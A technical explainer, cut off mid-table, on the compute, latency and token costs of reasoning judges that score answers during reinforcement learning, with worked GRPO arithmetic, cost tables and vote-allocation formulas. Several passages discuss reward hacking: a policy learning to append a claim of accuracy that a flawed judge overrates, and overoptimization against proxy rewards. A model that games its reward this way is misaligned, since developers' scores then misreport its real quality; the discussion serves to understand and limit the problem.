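# Compute and latency costs of reasoning judges in reinforcement learning

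## How a reasoning judge scores answers during training

A reasoning judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before grading another language model's answers. Developers use such judges in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well. A short piece of code can score the answer to a mathematics problem with a known result, or a program with a test suite. No such check exists for a condolence letter or a plain-language summary of a lease, so a second model often grades these.

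A training run can need millions of scores, and for each one a reasoning judge may write hundreds or thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The judge uses hardware that could otherwise generate more answers, and training may pause until it finishes. Other scorers use less compute, but the model being trained learns whatever the score rewards, including the scorer's mistakes.

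### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Each answer sampled from it is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, which compares each rollout with the others in its group.

Suppose a prompt asks what a rental deposit is for. The policy writes four answers, and a judge scores each from 0 to 9.

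| Rollout | Score | Score minus group mean | The same, if the judge wrongly gives C a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +3 | +2 |
| B | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | +3 |
| D | 1 | −4 | −5 |

Subtracting the mean score, 5, from each score gives the advantages in the third column. The original form of GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's scores, about 2.55 here, which gives +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. The update then raises the probability of every token in A and B and lowers the probability of every token in D, while C contributes nothing. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing those probabilities. Then the policy samples new answers and the cycle repeats.

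Only score differences within the group affect training. A judge that gives every answer one point too many does no harm, because the mean rises by the same point. An error on a single answer can also change the credit other answers receive. In the last column, overrating C makes it the most strongly reinforced of the four answers and removes all the credit B had earned.

Ties are a problem too. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group and the time spent grading it is wasted. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out this property of GRPO for problems that all or none of the samples solve. To separate answers more finely than whole numbers from 0 to 9 allow, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, weighted each possible score by the probability that the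 judge assigned to it. If the judge assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, for example, the reward is 7.4.

GRPO became attractive partly because it needs one fewer model than the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO takes its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which is trained during the run to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. A reasoning judge adds a large model back to the training run, but this model only runs inference and isn't trained.

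Large training runs require many scores. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step and trained one of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, which required 512 scores per step and about 5.3 million over the run. Simple rules could produce these scores because the tasks were mathematics, code and logic. On tasks without such rules, each rollout would need at least one judge call (a request to the judge).

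### One number, or a thousand tokens and then a number

The traditional scorer for tasks without an automatic check is a scalar reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number instead of text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer people preferred, until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher number. In use, it reads the prompt and answer once and outputs a score without giving reasons.

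A judge that generates text can either state its verdict at once, which takes little more compute than running a scalar model of the same size, or reason first. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of reasoning judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An RM-R1 model receives a prompt and two candidate answers, and first classifies the prompt as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning prompt, such as a mathematics problem, it solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its own solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria, justifies its choice of criteria, and evaluates both answers against the rubric. In both cases, it names the better answer only at the end.

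In one example, RM-R1 compared two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first lists eleven symptoms without explaining them, and the second explains seven. RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It identified some symptoms on the longer list, including vision loss, as atypical of the disease and chose the second answer. A version trained only with reinforcement learning, without first imitating reasoning written by stronger models, ranked relevance highest in its rubric and chose the first answer for its wide range of symptoms.

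In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter judge at its highest reasoning setting generated an average of 982 tokens of reasoning before each score, while a scalar model of the same size would have generated none.

The difference matters more than the token count suggests, because language models process input much faster than they generate output. Serving a request has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the hardware can process all the input tokens in parallel because they are known from the start. In the second, called decode, the model has to generate its output one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

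Decode also uses the hardware inefficiently. A graphics processor can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch data from its own memory. During prefill, it fetches the model's weights and applies them to hundreds or thousands of tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. *DistServe* (2024), a paper on serving language models, reports that an input of only 512 tokens brings an Nvidia A100 close to its computing limit with a 13-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that each decode step loads all the model's weights, plus the stored intermediate results for the text so far (the KV cache), to produce a single token. Memory speed therefore limits how fast decode can run, and most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

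A model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes. The processor has to read those 16 gigabytes from memory once to process a short answer, but 982 times, or nearly 16 terabytes in total, to write 982 tokens of reasoning for a single request processed alone.

A serving system usually processes many of the judge's requests together, so that each pass through the weights produces one token for every request in the batch. *ConServe* (2024) describes this as common practice, and it suits a training step with hundreds of rollouts to grade. Batching reduces the hardware time per token, but it does not shorten an individual judgment, because its tokens must still be generated in order. Each request also keeps its own KV cache, which grows with every token, and *SweetSpot* (2026) identifies the traffic from these caches as a serious load on memory when texts are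 long. The computation for prefill grows faster than the length of the input, so prefill also takes noticeable compute when the judge must read a very long rollout.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The number of judge calls per group depends on the judge's task. The simplest task is to score one answer on a scale. A group of four answers then takes four calls, and the scores go directly into the advantage calculation.

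Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one, because the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a score of 7 means. But GRPO requires a number for each rollout, so Liu, Yu and colleagues used the win rate. An answer that beats two of the other three in its group gets a reward of two thirds. Comparing every pair takes 6 calls for a group of four and 120 for a group of sixteen. A judge may also favour whichever answer it reads first, and running each pair in both orders to correct for this doubles the number of calls. When DeepSeek-AI prepared comparison data for one of its scalar reward models, it queried its judge four times on each pair, with the answers in randomly assigned order, and averaged the results. Each of these queries is a judge vote.

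A developer can also write the rubric in advance, or have a strong model write one for each prompt, and have the judge check an answer against its criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies. The judge can check the whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call, which keeps the questions narrow but requires more calls. With five criteria checked separately, a group of four answers takes 20 calls and a group of sixteen takes 80.

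### What the reasoning buys

Developers use reasoning judges despite the extra tokens because they usually pick the better answer more often than judges that don't reason. The standard evidence comes from reward benchmarks, which are collections of prompts with candidate answers and a label for the better one. Random guessing between two answers is right half the time on average.

Chen and colleagues' strongest reasoning judge, with 32 billion parameters, reached 83.9% accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests how judges handle subtle differences and style. The best scalar model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, reached 70.9%. On the older RewardBench, however, the same scalar model led by 95.1% to 90.9%. The two systems also differ in their underlying models and training data, so these results do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

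In a second, more closely matched experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues used the same 32-billion-parameter model and the same data to train a judge that reasons and a judge that answers directly. The reasoning judge averaged 81.2 over three benchmarks, and the direct one averaged 77.4. A third judge, which first learned from the written reasoning of stronger models and then went back to answering directly, averaged 77.8, so exposure to good reasoning during training explains little of the difference.

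The cleanest test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. When Liu, Yu and colleagues did this with the open model Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised its accuracy in comparing pairs from 79.8% to 85.0%. After they trained separate versions for the task, accuracy was 90.0% without reasoning and 94.8% with it, so reasoning cut errors roughly in half. However, their labels came from a larger reasoning model, and a reasoning judge may agree with that model partly because they work in similar ways.

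Other results are similar, with exceptions. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language legal benchmark, reports that reasoning usually improves accuracy. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of answers about images, found that reasoning clearly helped models with eight billion parameters but did little for larger ones, where extra reasoning sometimes appeared to amplify biases.

All of these tests are static, so the judge's decisions don't affect the answers it is given. During training, its decisions shape the next batch of answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey of the field, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that benchmark accuracy may not match a reward model's performance in reinforcement learning.

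### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

Suppose a judge overrates any answer that ends with a statement that the answer is accurate. If one in fifty benchmark answers ends this way, the flaw barely lowers the judge's accuracy on the benchmark. But in training, the first rollout with this ending gets a high score and a positive advantage, which makes the policy slightly more likely to produce the ending again. After enough steps, most rollouts have it, so the judge scores most rollouts too high.

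The proxy reward is the score used in training. It stands in for the gold reward, a more trusted score that might come from careful human readers or a much stronger model. Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, happens when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a setting where they could observe both quantities. Human labels are expensive, so they let a scalar reward model with six billion parameters define the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later declined, even as the proxy reward went on rising. For reinforcement learning a simple formula fitted the gold reward well:

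R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how fast they erode. The gold reward peaks where log d equals α/β − 1, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse as measured by the gold reward.

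Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxies of different sizes, so the proxies differed only in β. Larger proxies generally led to better gold scores. In this setting, a small proxy therefore lowered the best result that training could reach, as well as adding noise to the reward. The experiment compared only scalar models, so it does not show how a reasoning judge would perform, although Liu, Yu and colleagues later saw the same rise and fall with judges that answer directly.

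An ordinary training run has no gold reward to plot, because developers would train on any trustworthy score that took little enough compute to run at every step. The proxy reward looks good throughout, so developers have to guess when to stop. *DeepSeek-R1* used scalar reward models for general prompts. DeepSeek-AI added the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that training against that reward for longer could lead to reward hacking.

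## What it costs to judge every answer

The compute needed to judge a training run is the number of judge calls multiplied by the compute per call. A developer can estimate both before the run starts, and seemingly minor design choices can change either by a factor of ten or more.

### Counting the calls

Four numbers determine how many calls a training step needs:

judge calls per step = prompts × group size × votes × calls per rollout

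The number of rollouts is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of answers sampled per prompt. Each rollout needs one judge call if the judge scores whole answers, or one call per criterion if it checks criteria separately. Pairwise comparison needs a different count, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers per prompt.

With 128 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and one judge call per answer, a step takes 1,024 calls and a run of 1,000 steps takes about a million. Averaging four votes per answer raises the count to 4,096 calls per step. If the judge instead checks each rubric criterion separately, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, a step takes 7,680 calls. Doing both takes 30,720 calls per step, or 30 per answer.

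Judging a long agent trajectory can take even more calls. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. For each step of a trajectory, the judge uses one call to describe how the screen changed and another to identify what the agent clicked on, so a 30-step trajectory takes about 60 calls. The judge then searches for decisive evidence in a loop of up to eight rounds, in which it can query single screenshots.

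### The arithmetic in one call

A common estimate of the computation in one call is:

compute per call ≈ 2 × judge parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that the model does with each parameter for each token. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to compare the models in its training loop. The estimate ignores attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, so it is too low for very long texts.

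A mixture-of-experts judge sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, so only the active parameters, those used for each token, count in the formula. A judge with 100 billion parameters that uses 5 billion per token counts as a 5-billion-parameter model. But all 100 billion still have to fit in memory, which takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. When the judge serves many requests together, their tokens go to different experts, so the hardware may still have to read most of the weights on every pass.

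This example assumes a run with 1,024 rollouts per step, where the policy and the judge are both dense models with eight billion parameters. The policy reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 500-token answer. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and its grading instructions, which total 1,000 tokens. The reasoning lengths come from Liu, Yu and colleagues, who trained eight-billion-parameter judges at low, medium and high reasoning effort that averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict, respectively.

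| | Tokens written per step | Over 1,000 steps | Relative to the policy's output | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sampling answers | 512,000 | 512 million | 1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Judge, 43 tokens per verdict | 44,000 | 44 million | 0.09 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Judge, 200 tokens per verdict | 205,000 | 205 million | 0.4 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Judge, 982 tokens per verdict | 1.01 million | 1.01 billion | 2.0 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |

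At high effort, the judge writes about twice as much text as the policy. Even at low effort, it does more arithmetic than the policy does while sampling, because it reads 1,000 tokens for every answer. The grading instructions are identical in every call, so a server can avoid some of that reading by processing them once and reusing the stored results. Labiad and colleagues leave the input out of one of their estimates for this reason.

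The last column understates how much reasoning slows the judge. Writing 982 tokens instead of 43, or 23 times as many, less than doubles the arithmetic but increases the time much more, because memory speed limits decoding. The judge has to read all 16 gigabytes of its weights for each token it writes, which takes about 8 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 that reads roughly two terabytes per second. Processing the 1,000 input tokens takes about a tenth of a second if the processor reaches half its peak arithmetic speed. A single verdict therefore takes at least 0.45 seconds at low effort and about 8 seconds at high effort, nearly 18 times as long.

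The policy has the same mismatch between arithmetic and time. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating answers took substantially longer than a forward and backward pass at the same batch size and maximum length. This is despite the forward and backward pass requiring about three times as much arithmetic, by the usual estimate. The paper attributes the difference to the same memory limit, which affects gradient computation much less.

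Suppose the judge checks 7.5 criteria per answer in separate calls. If each check takes as much reasoning as a full verdict at high effort, the judge writes 7.5 million tokens per step and 7.5 billion over the run, nearly 15 times the policy's output. At low effort, it writes about 330,000 tokens per step, which is still less than the policy writes. The high figure is probably too high, since a narrow question should need less reasoning than an overall grade. But the judge also has to read the same answer 7.5 times, unless the server can reuse earlier computation.

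### Compute, hardware and waiting

People use "the cost of the judge" to mean at least three things. The first is total compute, the work that all the judge calls require. The second is reserved hardware, the number of processors set aside for the judge multiplied by the hours the run holds them, busy or idle. The third is waiting time, how long judging delays the next update.

Total compute, waiting time and reserved hardware can change separately. Doubling the number of graphics processors (GPUs) that serve the judge leaves total compute about the same, doubles the hardware reserved per hour, and can halve the waiting time if requests were queuing. But it doesn't shorten the longest single verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues capped their judges' output at 4,096 tokens. On the hardware in the example, a verdict that reaches this cap takes at least 33 seconds, however many other GPUs are free,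 and the advantages for its group can't be computed until it is finished.

Judge time is the summed duration of all the calls, so it can be longer than the delay to training. If 1,024 calls run in parallel and each takes 8 seconds, judge time is more than two hours, but the calls delay training by only 8 seconds.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their policies on four machines with eight A100s each and served the reasoning judge on four more of the same machines. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. That comes to about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. They say a reasoning judge can need at least as much compute as the policy because it has to grade every rollout. They trained judges without reasoning up to 14 billion parameters but stopped at eight billion for reasoning judges, because reasoning took more compute in both training and inference.

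We know from the even split what hardware they reserved, but not how much computation the judge did or how long the policy waited. If sampling and judging took turns, each set of machines would sit idle while the other worked, but would still add to the cost of the run. Liu, Xu and colleagues note in their survey that even a small reward model needs memory for its weights and KV cache, and often its own server, and that coordinating it with the policy can slow the whole system.

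Labiad and colleagues instead used a model already in their training setup as the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for hard mathematics problems. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model tried to solve the problems with those hints, then graded its own solutions. They reused it because a separate judge of similar quality would have been about as large and would have needed dedicated GPUs, though the grading still takes time.

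### How judging lengthens a training step

In a synchronous run, where each stage waits for the one before it, the time for a step is a sum:

step time = sampling time + judging time + updating time

Descriptions of GRPO often don't treat reward evaluation as a separate step. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026), for example, divides a training step into sampling, a forward pass and a backward pass. It counts reward evaluation as part of the forward pass because it typically takes much less compute and can run at the same time. That is reasonable when a short program checks the answer, but a reasoning judge adds a second round of text generation, which is already slow. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) measured GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with automatically checkable rewards on four Nvidia A40s. Sampling took at least half of the training time, and beyond a certain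 batch size it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts. Judging time should grow in the same way once there are enough calls to keep the judge's hardware fully used.

Labiad and colleagues give a breakdown of a representative step, which took about 413 seconds.

| Stage | Approximate time | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the hints (the model in training) | 18 s | 4% |
| Answering with the hints (frozen model) | 300 s | 73% |
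| Judging the answers | 85 s | 21% |
| Updating the model | 10 s | 2% |

Their reward requires unusually many judge calls. For each problem, the trained model writes eight sets of hints, and the frozen model writes 128 answers for each set. The judge is called once per answer, so each problem takes 1,024 calls and a batch of 64 problems takes 65,536. The judge completed about 770 calls per second.

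The judge could work that fast because it doesn't reason. It receives the correct answer and the model's answer, and replies with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". A judge that wrote 982 tokens each time would write about 64 million tokens per step. The answers averaged about 820 tokens and took 300 seconds to write. If the same model wrote the judgments at the same speed, judging would take around 360 seconds, and the step would grow from 413 to almost 690 seconds. This extrapolation suggests that a reasoning judge would take up about half of the step instead of a fifth.

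The share matters because it limits what a faster judge can save. If judging takes up a share s of the step and a new method makes it k times as fast, the step shrinks by

fraction of step time saved = s × (1 − 1/k)

In the measured step, a judge ten times as fast would cut judging time from 85 seconds to 8.5 and the whole step to about 337 seconds, saving 19%. Removing the judge would save only 21%. In the hypothetical step with the reasoning judge, the same speedup would save about 47%. So a paper can truthfully report a tenfold cut in judge time while the training run finishes only slightly sooner. The cut still reduces total compute, and it may free reserved hardware for other work.

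Wan and colleagues timed a judge that generates much more text. When they ran it only after each trajectory had ended, a round of interaction between the agent and its computer took 58.5 seconds on average. Of this, 18.3 seconds were overhead beyond the agent's and the environment's own work, mostly spent waiting for the judge. Overhead took 24.1 of 61.0 seconds for tasks in the Chrome browser, but only 10.2 of 59.2 seconds for operating-system tasks. The most a faster judge could save therefore ranged from about 17% to 40% of the time per round, depending on the task, even though the judge and policy model were the same.

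Chen and colleagues write that sampling and judging times are often similar for complex tasks. If they are equal and the update is short, judging takes up nearly half of a synchronous step, in line with the extrapolation above. This share probably has no typical value, though, because it depends on how long the policy's answers and the judge's outputs are and how many GPUs each model has.

### Why published cost ratios differ so much

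Liu, Xu and colleagues collected reported costs for scalar reward models and for generative ones, which write text before giving a verdict. The figures come from papers on the Structural Reward Model, RLBFF and CAMEL. The CAMEL paper uses Chen and colleagues' RM-R1 as its generative comparison.

| Paper and setting | Cheaper scorer | Generative model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Reward Model, public data | 18.7 s per 1,000 samples | 92.5 s per 1,000 samples | 4.95 |
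| Structural Reward Model, industrial data | 21.3 s per 1,000 samples | 106.1 s per 1,000 samples | 4.98 |
| RLBFF | under 0.1 s per task | over 10 s per task | over 100 |
| CAMEL, on RewardBench | 1 output token | about 900 output tokens | about 900 |
| CAMEL, on RM-Bench | 1 output token | about 1,100 output tokens | about 1,100 |

Much of the spread in this table, where a reasoning judge appears to need anywhere from five to a thousand times as much compute or time as a scalar model, comes from differences in units. The systems also differ in their models and in how much text they generate.

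At high effort, the eight-billion-parameter judge from the earlier example produces 982 times as many tokens as a scalar model of the same size reading the same 1,000 tokens, counting the scalar score as one token. For a single request, the judge takes about 8 seconds and the scalar model about a tenth of a second, a ratio of roughly 80. The judge does only twice as much arithmetic, because both models have to read the prompt and the answer.

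Batching brings the time ratio closer to the arithmetic ratio. If 64 requests share each pass through the weights, decoding one verdict uses about 0.12 seconds of GPU time instead of nearly 8. Reading the input adds a tenth of a second, bringing the total to a little over twice the scalar model's time. KV cache traffic and imperfect scheduling push the real figure higher, so the Structural Reward Model's ratio of about 5 is plausible for large batches. RLBFF's ratio of over 100 looks more like the ratio for single requests.

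Papers don't always make clear whether the time they report is the wait for one decision or an average over many decisions made in parallel. *EnGRICH* (2026), which studies generative reward models trained with human critiques, states that its time per sample is the time for a whole evaluation, including loading the model, divided by the number of decisions that eight copies of the model produced. This figure can be far lower than the time anyone waits for a decision. If each of eight copies handles 100 requests at once and finishes them in 40 seconds, the time per sample is 0.05 seconds, even though every request took 40 seconds.

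The batched figure better predicts how many GPU-hours the judge will use in a training run. The time for a single request matters more when a few slow verdicts delay a training step. The token ratio is mainly useful for estimating the bill from a provider that charges by the token.

### Paying by the token, and training the judge

A developer who uses another company's model as the judge doesn't reserve any hardware for it and pays for tokens instead:

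cost = calls × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

Suppose a million tokens cost $1 to read and $4 to write. Judging the example run, which makes 1.024 million calls over 1,000 steps, would then cost about $1,200 at low effort and $5,000 at high effort. Checking 7.5 criteria separately at high effort would raise this to about $38,000. Most of the high-effort cost is for writing, so shorter reasoning saves money at first. Once the judge writes only a few dozen tokens, as at low effort, most of the cost is for reading and shortening the reasoning further saves little.

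The choice of judge can affect cost even more than the length of its reasoning. Wan and colleagues compared several judges on the same 43 trajectories, pricing both open and commercial models in dollars per token. Their own judge, built on a nine-billion-parameter model, was the cheapest at every trajectory length. A judge built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex cost about 100 times as much, which would be affordable for a small evaluation but hard to justify for every rollout in a large training run.

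Training a judge also takes compute, which the formulas above leave out. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate a stronger model, then improved them with reinforcement learning. Based on the training times they report, the first stage took roughly 160 to 240 GPU-hours and the second roughly 640 to 1,280. The total is at most about 40% of the 3,840 GPU-hours reserved for the judge in a single policy run, but it excludes the compute the stronger model used to label the training data.

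Labeling a judge's training data can take more compute than training the judge. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite HRM, a reward model for individual reasoning steps. Generating its training data took about 2,457 GPU-hours, and training the model took about 120. They also warn that many papers leave out the hardware or the training time, so the published figures may not be representative. A developer can spread this compute over every run that uses the judge. But the policy's answers change during training, and a judge that becomes unreliable on the new ones may need fresh labels and more training.

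## Dividing a budget between judging and sampling

A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it for more rollouts, more judge votes per rollout, or a better judge. A short calculation largely determines how to divide compute between rollouts and votes, but it accounts only for the judge's random error, not the consistent errors that a policy exploits.

### How many votes to buy

Each update averages contributions from many rollouts. This average is noisy because the rollouts vary in quality, so a different sample would have given a different average. The judge also adds noise if it scores the same answer differently each time.

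Let s² be the variance of the true scores between rollouts, and t² the variance of the judge's random error in one vote. Averaging K independent votes reduces the judge's part to t²/K. With M rollouts, the variance of the average score is

variance = (s² + t²/K) / M

Suppose it costs p to sample a rollout and train on it, and j to obtain one vote. A budget C then pays for C / (p + Kj) rollouts, which gives

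variance = (s² + t²/K)(p + Kj) / C

Only two of the terms in this product depend on K. The term s²jK grows with every vote, because votes use up budget that could have paid for rollouts, and the term t²p/K shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

K = √(t²p / s²j)

Extra votes are therefore worthwhile when the judge is noisy compared with the spread between answers and a vote uses little compute compared with a rollout. The formula does not depend on the budget C, so a developer with more compute should sample more rollouts and keep the number of votes the same.

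Survey statisticians call this two-stage sampling. A researcher who pays once to reach a village and again for each interview must decide how many households to visit in each village, and the answer has the same form. *DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related square-root rule from stratified sampling to divide rollouts among prompts.

The table shows the variance for a judge when t² is half of s², in units where s², p and C are all 1.

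| Votes per rollout | Vote costs as much as a rollout | Vote costs a tenth of a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 9.56 | 1.91 |

When a vote takes as much compute as a rollout, the formula gives K ≈ 0.7. Each rollout needs at least one vote, so one is best, and a second raises the variance by 25%. When a vote takes a tenth as much compute as a rollout, K ≈ 2.2 and two votes are best. However, two votes lower the variance by only 9% compared with one, and any number from one to four keeps the variance within about 10% of the minimum.

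The two columns roughly match the range of reasoning lengths in the earlier example run, where a high-effort verdict was about twice as long as the answer it graded and a low-effort verdict was less than a tenth as long. If generating tokens takes up most of the compute for both judging and sampling, a high-effort judge should vote once and a low-effort judge perhaps twice.

The same arithmetic applies to a better judge. If it uses four times as much compute per vote, the compute for one of its votes could instead produce four votes from the weaker judge. If random error were the only problem, the better judge would be worth using only if its t² were less than a quarter of the weaker judge's.

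### How noisy a judge is in practice

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise directly in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their reward combines a language model's verdicts on separate rubric criteria with an overall score from the same kind of judge. Short programs also check any explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word count or a required phrase.

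Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 answers each, kept the answers fixed, and scored every group ten times. Without the programs, 18.6% of advantages changed sign between scorings, which reverses what training teaches about the answer. Adding the programs cut the rate to 11.8%. Neither figure is a general rate for language model judges, because the prompts were picked to have answers that differed in how many of the checkable requirements they met.

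The flip rate gives a rough value for t²/s². If 18.6% is the chance that two scorings disagree about an answer's sign, and both the scores and the errors follow bell curves, t² is about a fifth of s², which makes this judge less noisy than the one in the table. If a vote takes a tenth as much compute as a rollout, K is 1.4, and one vote and two votes do equally well. If votes take more compute than that, one is clearly better.

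Under the same assumptions, going from 18.6% to 11.8% by voting alone would take almost three votes per answer. The programs achieved the same reduction with almost no compute. They also reduced how often the reward ranked an answer above one that met more of the requirements, from 14.8% to 3.1%. That second improvement is partly built in, because the same programs contribute to the reward and define the correct ranking.

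In training runs that differed only in the reward, adding the programs also raised the average score across three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9. Most of the gain came on the two benchmarks that test explicit instructions.

Most flips affect answers with small advantages, which have little influence on the update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models independent judge errors within a GRPO group and notes that answers near the group mean change sign most often. With t² at a fifth of s² and a group of 16, an answer one standard deviation from the mean gets the wrong sign about 1% of the time, compared with about 28% for an answer a quarter of a standard deviation away.

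### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each rollout as a separate measurement, but the rollouts in a GRPO group share a baseline, their mean score. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of this baseline for pass-or-fail rewards. For a prompt with n rollouts, the variance of the gradient is proportional to (n − 1)/n² when each rollout's baseline includes its own score, and to 1/(n − 1) when it doesn't.

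Independent judge noise adds to the variance of the reward, so the same factor multiplies the noise variance. With the second version, if the group has eight rollouts and each vote takes a tenth of the compute of a rollout, spending compute on a second vote lowers the variance by about 8% instead of 9%. The shared baseline therefore changes the answer only slightly, except in very small groups.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more. Weng and colleagues compare a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both have the same advantages, about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the small differences in the second group are judge noise, training gives them as much weight as the real differences in the first.

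Weng and colleagues instead subtract the mean and multiply by a fixed 6, which gives advantages of ±3 for the first group and ±0.3 for the second. In a test run, this version improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. They describe the run as a diagnostic, and it used a different judge from their main experiments. A developer who keeps the division has more reason to collect extra votes, particularly for groups whose answers are close in quality.

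The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but a judge that misreads an answer once will often misread it again. If half of the error variance is the same in every vote on an answer, more votes can shrink only the other half. For the judge in the table, when a vote takes a tenth of the compute of a rollout, the best K then falls from 2.2 to 1.4, and a second vote gains nothing. Measuring the variation between repeated scorings, as Weng and colleagues did, doesn't reveal the shared error, because it is the same in every scoring.

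### Errors that votes preserve

Some repeated errors are harmless in the long run. If a judge always overrates one particular answer for no general reason, it probably underrates another, and the two errors cancel over many rollouts. But if it overrates answers that share a recognisable feature, the errors don't cancel, because the policy can produce that feature more often and receive the extra reward each time.

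The judge described earlier overrates any answer that ends by stating that it is accurate. Suppose this ending adds one point to the score, and each vote has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the judge grades two equally good answers and only one has the ending, that answer scores higher about 76% of the time with one vote each and about 98% of the time with nine votes each.

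Averaging more votes brings the score closer to the judge's typical opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. When it is wrong, the model being trained learns the wrong lesson more reliably. Extra votes can still help overall because they also make real differences in quality easier to see. Making the judge deterministic, so that it always writes its most likely next token, has a similar drawback: it stops the scores from varying but leaves the mistakes in place. It also makes additional votes useless because they are all the same.

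Reducing a systematic error requires a different source of judgment, such as a stronger model, a program that checks a requirement exactly, or the same model with a narrower question. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared narrower questions with voting, using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which the judge has to find the first wrong step. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so judging each step in its own call takes about as much compute as eight votes on the whole solution.

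The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Judge | One call | Eight votes | One call per step | Per step, with repeated votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Judging step by step beat eight votes for all four models, though by less than a point for the second model. On the easiest of the four problem sets, a single call to that model scored 83.9, above both eight votes (82.2) and one call per step (80.3). The combination in the last column scored highest overall, but if each step gets eight votes, it takes about 60 calls per solution, which would be hard to run for every rollout in training. The benchmark also doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, so it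 shows only that changing the question can help more than repeating it, for a similar amount of compute.

### More answers or heavier judging

The best direct comparisons between sampling and judging come from inference, where a system generates several answers to a problem and returns one of them. The model's weights don't change during inference, so the judge's errors don't affect later answers.

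In the simplest version, best-of-N, a judge scores N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compared a reasoning judge choosing among 8 answers with non-reasoning scorers choosing among 64, and describes the compute as comparable. The results are averages over three answering models and seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with some code and science.

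| Judge | Parameters | Score with 8 answers | Score with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
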